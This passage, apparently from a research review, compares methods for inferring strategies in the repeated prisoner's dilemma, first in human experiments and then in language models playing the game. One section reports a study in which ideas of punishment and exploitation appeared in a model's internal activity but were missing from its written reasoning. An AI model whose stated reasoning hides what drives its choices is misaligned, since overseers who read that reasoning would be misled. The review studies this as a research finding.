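They also checked whether their method would mistake fixed rules for randomising. They simulated groups of 50 players who used fixed rules in the proportions from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, with 20 choices each after the first round. The method wrongly chose semi-grim in 1.6 per cent of runs. With the proportions from the disputed treatment, it chose semi-grim in none of 100 runs, but in 78 it classified the players as switching between fixed rules.

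This is reassuring only if real players use rules like the simulated ones. Romero and Rosokha's 2017 participants often wrote rules that depended on the last three or more rounds, and such a rule can look random in a model that uses only the last round. Backhaus and Breitmoser did not test rules that long. They allowed for a memory of two rounds and found that it improved the fit too little to justify the added complexity.

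### What people choose when they may randomise

In a later experiment, Romero and Rosokha asked people directly for their chances of cooperating. Participants set a slider from 0 to 100 per cent for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which allowed 101⁵ strategies, about ten billion. The payoffs were Dal Bó and Fréchette's with R = 32, and δ was 0.95. Of the 158 participants, 124 passed a quiz on the instructions and played 60 supergames. As in the 2017 experiment, they first chose each move themselves, then set a strategy that they could overrule. For the last 40 supergames they watched the computer play their strategy, with one chance to revise it halfway through.

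In the final strategies, 83 of the 124 people (67 per cent) randomised after at least one outcome. This is strong evidence against the idea that everybody wants to follow a fixed rule. But 37 people had built exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect, out of ten billion possible strategies. When Romero and Rosokha grouped similar strategies together, 66 people fell into the three groups around those rules. Many of the randomisers in these groups had set a slider to 5 instead of 0, or to 95 instead of 100.

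Nobody played exact semi-grim, which cooperates with certainty after cc, defects with certainty after dd and uses one intermediate probability after both cd and dc. Only 10 people qualified even with a tolerance of 25 percentage points on each condition. The most common strategy with substantial randomising was a noisy form of tit-for-tat, which 21 people used. A typical member of this group cooperated with probability 0.95 after cc, 0.25 after cd, 0.60 after dc and 0.10 after dd, and so was more likely to cooperate when the other player had just cooperated.

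Romero and Rosokha then estimated strategies from the moves alone, without using the slider data. Using Breitmoser's list of strategy types, they estimated that semi-grim was the most common, at 35 per cent. The people classified as semi-grim came from five different groups, and the largest number were close to grim trigger. Semi-grim fits so many people because it predicts the right move after cc and dd, where most choices occur, and has a free parameter for the rest. Breitmoser's list also ignores the first round, so people who open differently can be classified as the same type. Estimates based on the 20 fixed rules that Fudenberg and colleagues had listed were better at identifying the popular strategies, although they classified noisy tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat.

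Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that people whose strategies were missing from the list were counted as semi-grim. They are right, but people in ordinary experiments may also use unlisted strategies, and nobody can check whether they do.

They also reply that writing a strategy changes behaviour. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, cooperation after cd was 35 per cent when people chose directly, 27 per cent when they could overrule their strategies, and 17 and 12 per cent in the two blocks in which the computer played for them. Backhaus and Breitmoser attribute the drop to risk. A cautious person may refuse to pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 or nothing with equal chance, yet pay $80 for twenty of them, because the wins and losses even out. A strategy that plays 20 supergames spreads risk in the same way, so people may choose differently than they would one move at a time. Romero and Rosokha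 suggest that deliberation and learning could also explain the drop. If any of these explanations is right, the sliders are weak evidence of what people do after cd when they choose directly.

The sliders may also have encouraged randomising, because 99 of the 101 positions on each slider gave a random choice. In two further treatments, Romero and Rosokha first asked people to choose between a fixed and a random rule, and let rules look back up to eight rounds. The share of people who randomised fell to 53 per cent at δ = 0.95 and 55 per cent at δ = 0.75, a drop that could be due to chance. But the amount of randomness in the resulting moves halved, so some of the original randomising was probably a substitute for longer memory.

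People also randomised less with experience. Between the two blocks that the computer played, 67 of the 84 people with some randomness in their strategy changed their strategy, compared with 8 of the 38 with none. Of those whose randomness changed, 48 reduced it and 24 increased it. Fixed strategies earned more against this population, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat earned the most. Semi-grim may therefore describe people who are still working out how to play. In Backhaus and Breitmoser's data, however, the advantage in fit of randomising strategies over fixed rules grew in the second halves of sessions. The results may differ because people have less reason to think a strategy through when they make ordinary choices than when they must write it down.

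### Grouping people without a list

Cluster analysis does not require a list of strategies. Heller and Tubul described each of 1,734 people in the surveyed experiments by five numbers, the person's cooperation rates in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They then used a program to group similar people, and settled on five groups.

| Closest fixed rule | Share of people | First round | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
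|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 7% | 18% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 85% | 98% | 29% | 75% | 6% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 74% | 96% | 26% | 16% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with defection | 20% | 22% | 95% | 39% | 52% | 7% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 80% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 61% |

None of the groups has Breitmoser's pattern, but the average over everybody does, with people cooperating 31 per cent of the time after cd and 35 per cent after dc. Heller and Tubul explain this by how often each group reached cd and dc. The defectors in the first row rarely cooperated after either, but they reached dc almost four times as often as cd, so they lower the average after dc much more. Without them, the averages are no longer nearly equal, at 33 per cent after cd and 48 per cent after dc.

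Heller and Tubul also scored how well the models fit, from 0 for a coin toss to 100 for the best that any model could do with each person's own five cooperation rates. Their five clusters scored 85, three semi-grim types like Backhaus and Breitmoser's scored 83, and five fixed rules with errors scored 78. The clusters' lead over the semi-grim types is small, and the comparison favours the clusters because each person could go to the best of five groups instead of three, and because Heller and Tubul held the semi-grim probabilities constant across all the games, whereas Backhaus and Breitmoser estimate them for each treatment.

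Clustering has a more serious problem when there are few observations of each person. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and clustered them by their share of heads. They always got at least three groups, which differed only by luck, including one that seemed to throw heads about 15 per cent of the time and another about 85 per cent.

Heller and Tubul's tit-for-tat and grim-trigger groups differ mainly in their cooperation after dc, at 75 and 16 per cent. Members of these groups faced dc only about four and six times on average, so luck could account for much of that difference. About a third of the 1,734 people never met at least one of the four outcomes, and Heller and Tubul filled the gaps with the person's overall cooperation rate, which adds more artificial differences. The five groups therefore suggest that the semi-grim average could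 hide different kinds of people, but they are weaker evidence that it does.

Longer games should make it easier to tell fixed rules from randomising. In the 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, some participants kept the same partner and another 96 met a new partner every round. The clustering program sorted these 96 into 11 subgroups, three more than it found with fixed partners. Changing partners made behaviour less settled, and only 52 per cent of the 96 said that the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 80 per cent of those with a fixed partner.

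Montero-Porras and colleagues described each subgroup with a hidden Markov model. Its hidden states are phases of play, and each phase has its own probabilities for every combination of last outcome and response. A player can move on to a later phase but never return to an earlier one, so the phases capture learning, unlike the states of tit-for-tat, which a player enters and leaves repeatedly. Some people who ended up cooperating had at first behaved roughly like tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but few applied either rule consistently.

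Because the model works with probabilities and pools the members of a subgroup, it cannot show whether any one person follows a fixed rule. It does suggest that changing rules partway through a game is another source of apparent randomness. Someone who plays tit-for-tat for 25 rounds and always defects afterwards will look like a randomiser to anyone who pools all 100 rounds. Data also remain scarce even in a long game, because fixed pairs mostly settle into cc or dd and then rarely face the outcomes on which the theories disagree.

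### Data that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to put the same person in the same situation many times. Suppose the opponent's first three moves are C, C, D in every supergame. Whenever the person cooperates in all three rounds, they face the same history, so any fixed rule prescribes the same move in round 4, however much of that history it uses. If the person's moves in round 4 vary more than occasional slips would explain, they are randomising, still learning, or reacting to earlier supergames. Running the test late in a session would reduce the effect of learning.

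About twelve repetitions per person would be enough to distinguish occasional slips from randomising. Someone who means to defect but slips 5 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of cooperating at least twice in twelve tries, compared with 91 per cent for someone who cooperates with probability 0.3. In the experiments that Heller and Tubul analysed, people faced cd only about six times each on average, and with differing histories. Only a computer could play the opponent regularly enough to produce the repetitions needed, which is a drawback because people may treat a program differently from a human.

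Another approach is to raise the stakes. If people cooperate after cd because they are careless, they should do it less when it costs more. *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (Andres, Bao, Breitmoser and colleagues, 2026), a plan registered in June 2026, describes an experiment to test this. It will use two versions of the game, each played with small payoff differences and with differences four times as large, while keeping the thresholds for cooperation the same. The researchers predict that higher stakes will speed up learning about how to open but leave responses to cc, cd, dc and dd unchanged.

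The plan also tests the two views against each other on data that nobody has yet seen. One model contains always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The other contains always defect and two semi-grim strategies, whose probabilities of cooperating are fixed beforehand at 0.95 after cc, 0.33 after cd or dc, and 0.05 after dd. Andres and colleagues expect the second to fit better. At a continuation probability of 2/3 and with about 40 supergames, each person would face cd perhaps eight times, which is still few for judging individuals. The first model also leaves out the tit-for-tat that opens with defection, which up to 18 per cent of people specified in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, and every rule that looks back more than one round. If the semi-grim model fits better, that would therefore count against the three fixed rules tested, but a longer list of fixed rules might still do better.

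## Reading strategies from the play of language models

A researcher could test whether a player randomises by putting them in the same situation a dozen times. This is hard with people but easy with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researcher describes the game in a written prompt, lists the moves so far and records the reply. Each trial is a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones, so the model cannot learn between trials.

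Language models' choices are also cheaper to collect than people's. Anwar and Georgalos (2026, *Playing Against the Machine*) paid 234 people about £3,500 in total for 7,020 choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*) collected 240,000 choices from six language models for less than $160.

### What a model writes and what it does

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make it unnecessary to infer a strategy from their moves. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested how far that reasoning explains the moves. They had a mid-sized model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five programmed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each sentence of the model's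 reasoning, they interrupted it with two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about the next move.

The reasoning did affect the moves. Against always cooperate, the model identified the opponent 2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 88 per cent afterwards, and the probability of the best reply, defection, rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Against tit-for-tat, however, the probability of the best reply, cooperation, fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds in which the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier and then abandoned it.

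The written reasoning is also only a partial account, according to Tirapongprasert and colleagues. They used a technique that converts a model's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing. Words about punishment appeared in the internal activity but not in the written reasoning in 71 per cent of rounds, and words about exploitation did so in 74 per cent. The technique cannot show that these ideas decided the move. Even a complete account would explain only one choice after one history, whereas a strategy specifies a choice after every possible history.

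### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos estimated the strategies that people and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, used when playing each other. Each person played seven supergames with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. The AI started each supergame with no memory of earlier ones. One group could not chat with the AI, a second chatted with it before each supergame, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

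Both players cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds without chat, 81 per cent with chat before the supergame and 83 per cent with chat before every round. When two people played each other, both cooperated in 69 per cent of rounds. The table gives the estimated percentage of human players using each strategy, from a fixed list of six. T2 answers a defection with two defections and then cooperates again.

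| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat before supergame | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| T2 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| *Rounds that follow a defection* | 47 | 16 | 16 | 29 |

People who chatted with the AI cooperated about equally often whether they chatted once or every round, but their estimated strategies differ. The share playing grim trigger falls from 56 per cent with one chat to 12 per cent with a chat every round, while the share playing always cooperate rises from 14 to 40 per cent. The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.005) and the rise is borderline (p = 0.055).

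Always-cooperate and grim trigger make the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds in these groups, about five per person, came after a defection in the same supergame. With chat before every round, the AI defected first in at most six of 378 supergames, so people rarely had an unprovoked defection to punish. The estimates therefore depend mainly on what people did after they had defected first. Someone who defects once, sees the AI defect in reply and then cooperates again looks like an always-cooperate player who slipped, while someone who keeps defecting looks like a grim-trigger player. Chatting every round gave people a chance to repair cooperation, and the change in shares is better evidence of such repairs than of how people would respond to an unprovoked defection.

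The share of tit-for-tat also differs greatly between partners, at 40 per cent when people chat with another person and zero when they chat with the AI. But the two groups differed in other ways. The human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while the people who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and had 120 seconds.

The AI's strategy is easiest to read in the games without chat, where people often defected and the AI had to respond. In these games, tit-for-tat has an estimated share of 90 per cent. The AI's error rate is 3 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the people it played, so it can have randomised only a little. With chat before the supergame, the AI's estimated shares are 47 per cent tit-for-tat and 43 per cent grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this shift to the different histories the AI faced, since its observed behaviour hardly changed.

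They also compared players' messages with their play. When the AI stated a rule in the chat, it was reciprocity or permanent punishment 98 per cent of the time, which agrees with the estimates. People's messages matched the estimates less well, since no message between two people described tit-for-tat, the strategy with the largest estimated share in that group.

### Sorting games into four textbook strategies

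Strategy frequency estimation pools a player's supergames, while a classifier labels one game at a time. Researchers simulate players with known strategies, train the classifier to identify the strategy from the moves, and then run it on play whose strategy they don't know. Two studies by overlapping teams applied this method to ten-round games between language models, using four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift.

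The first is *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), in which Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained several classifiers on simulated play with error rates of 0 and 5 per cent. The best, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time), was about 94 per cent accurate on play with errors. They applied it to four older models and kept only the games where it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. The LSTM classified Llama 3.1 405B as win-stay, lose-shift in 47 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 34 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was split mainly between always cooperate (32 per cent) and win-stay, lose-shift (30 per cent), and Mistral Large was spread fairly evenly over all four strategies.

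These shares are difficult to interpret. Huynh and colleagues counted a game under every strategy that fitted it, so a game in which both players cooperate throughout counts toward always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. The filter also drops games that resemble none of the four strategies. The paper contradicts itself too, because its conclusion describes Llama as often defaulting to always defect.

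Han and colleagues improved the method by first checking each of 24,000 ten-move records for exact matches with the four strategies. If exactly one matched, they used it as the label. If several matched, an LSTM chose among them, and if none did, it chose among all four. They trained the LSTM only on simulated play, with error rates of 0 and 5 per cent. Its accuracy was 98.5 per cent on simulated games held back from training. On games with error rates not used in training, accuracy fell to 93.6 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent and 81.1 per cent at 20 per cent.

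Summed across the labels, the figures Han and colleagues report show that 23 per cent of the records fitted one strategy exactly, 17 per cent fitted several, and 60 per cent fitted none. The 17 per cent that fitted several are unsurprising with only ten rounds, and nearly all of them were labelled always cooperate. The labels for the two conditional strategies have the weakest support, since about 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97 per cent of the win-stay, lose-shift labels went to records that no strategy fitted. Han and colleagues therefore warn that a label shows resemblance and is "not an identification of the strategy a model is running".

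The models could have followed the four strategies with occasional slips and still left about 60 per cent of the records unmatched. A player who slips in 9 per cent of rounds gets through ten rounds without a slip only 39 per cent of the time. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest strategy more often, in about 2.1 rounds out of ten on average, compared with about 3.3 for two players who toss a fair coin in every round. The accuracy figures offer little reassurance here, because they come from simulated players who used one of the four strategies. The method would also give one of the four labels to a player using another strategy, such as grim trigger.

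Cooperation rates after each outcome do not require labels. People cooperate about equally often after cd and dc, at 31 and 33 per cent in the data Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected. All the models Han and colleagues studied cooperated more after cd than after dc, by 5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14 for GPT-5.4 Nano, 40 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 50 for Grok 4.20 and 84 for Qwen3. These models therefore mostly tended to repeat their own last move, whereas tit-for-tat would give a gap of 100 points in the other direction.

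Pooling players with different prompts probably explains some of this. The prompts of half the players included "You are cooperative", and those of the other half included "You are selfish". Qwen3 cooperated 7 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 80 per cent under the second, the reverse of what the words suggest. In the pooled data, a player's last move predicts its next one even if no player bases its next move on its last.

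### Programs instead of machines

A classifier can only return strategies on its list. Wang and colleagues needed no list when they searched for programs that predict human play in rock-paper-scissors. They ran the same search on the play of four language models. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 programmed opponents that the human players had faced, making 90,000 choices in total.

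Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the opponents with fixed patterns, mainly because they exploited the patterns sooner. People had similar win rates by the end. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, won less often as its games went on.

The simplest programs that predicted well suggest a reason. They all track the opponent's moves, but in different detail. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B count how often the opponent has played each of the three moves. The programs for the two Gemini models use a table of nine numbers that records which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses 27 numbers. If an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors, the three counts stay almost equal and don't help predict the next move, while the nine-number table soon predicts every move.

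Small machines cannot keep such records. After 300 rounds, the three counts can take 45,451 combinations of values, and a machine that kept exact counts would need a separate state for each. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, the rule "cooperate if the opponent has cooperated in more than 60 per cent of rounds so far" can be written in one line of code, but no machine with a fixed number of states can follow it in supergames of every length. Programs can also change their probabilities gradually as payoffs come in, whereas a Moore machine switches between a few fixed responses.

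That flexibility makes programs harder to compare, because no general method can check whether any two programs are the same strategy, while a computer can easily do this for machines. Many of the programs in the search predicted play almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues picked the simplest one within a small margin of the best. They treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and don't claim that people or models work this way internally. Each program also describes an average player, so the program for people could hide the same kind of mixture that noisy grim may hide.

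### Choosing the history

Wang and colleagues and the two classifier studies analyse histories that arose in play. With a language model, the researcher can instead write the history in the prompt, even if it includes moves the model would not have made. For example, the history can include the outcome cd followed by cc, which separates noisy grim from grim trigger but may be rare in laboratory play.

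There are 85 possible histories of up to three rounds, counting the empty one, so collecting 100 replies to each takes 8,500 replies. Han and colleagues paid between about $4 and $67 for 40,000 choices, depending on the model, so the whole set would cost less than $15 at similar prices. The replies would show directly whether the model follows a fixed rule, since it would then cooperate almost always or almost never after each history. If the last round is enough to predict the next move, the 16 three-round histories ending in the same outcome should also produce the same cooperation rate.

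Such prompts can also serve as the membership queries in Angluin's learning algorithm. A model's replies can vary, so the researcher would have to repeat each query and take the more common answer. The researcher could replace equivalence queries with tests of a proposed machine on randomly chosen histories. A researcher can also limit the model's memory. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed their model only the last ten rounds, so its next move could not depend on earlier ones.

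Anwar and Georgalos, Huynh and colleagues, and Han and colleagues match play to strategies from a list, while Wang and colleagues fit programs to play. None of the four papers gives the states and transitions of a machine fitted to a language model's play.

### One model, many prompts

A machine fitted this way might describe the prompt as much as the model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff, writing the instruction as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In ten-round games, changing the format alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's by only one. GPT-5.2 is also the model that Anwar and Georgalos studied, so the 90 per cent share for tit-for-tat may hold only for their instructions.

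Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which should not matter in game theory because it leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27 per cent of the time when the payoffs were multiplied by 0.01 and 91 per cent when they were doubled. The cooperation rates of the other models in the main analysis changed by 8 to 24 percentage points, in different directions, so the average over models hides much of the effect. Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, although the Chinese and Arabic versions worded the goal differently as well.

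Another problem is that a language model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma, which is often discussed in its training text, and reproduce textbook advice. Its moves would then be a poor guide to what it does in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives. Leaving the game's name out of the prompt is not enough to hide the game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this but used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Axelrod's tournaments, and in one round the model named tit-for-tat in its reasoning.

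A familiar story in the prompt can also mislead. Han and colleagues described the game as a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" could mean loyal to one's partner or helpful to the police. They suggest that this ambiguity is the most likely reason Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told to be selfish. A researcher could check for effects of the story by presenting the same incentives in several unrelated stories, fitting a machine to each, and keeping only the transitions that stay the same across them.

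Even that machine would describe only one version of a model. Han and colleagues left their sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, out of the main analysis because its provider offered it as a preview under an undated name, so later researchers may not be able to test the same system. Anwar and Georgalos avoided this problem by using a dated version of GPT-5.2.
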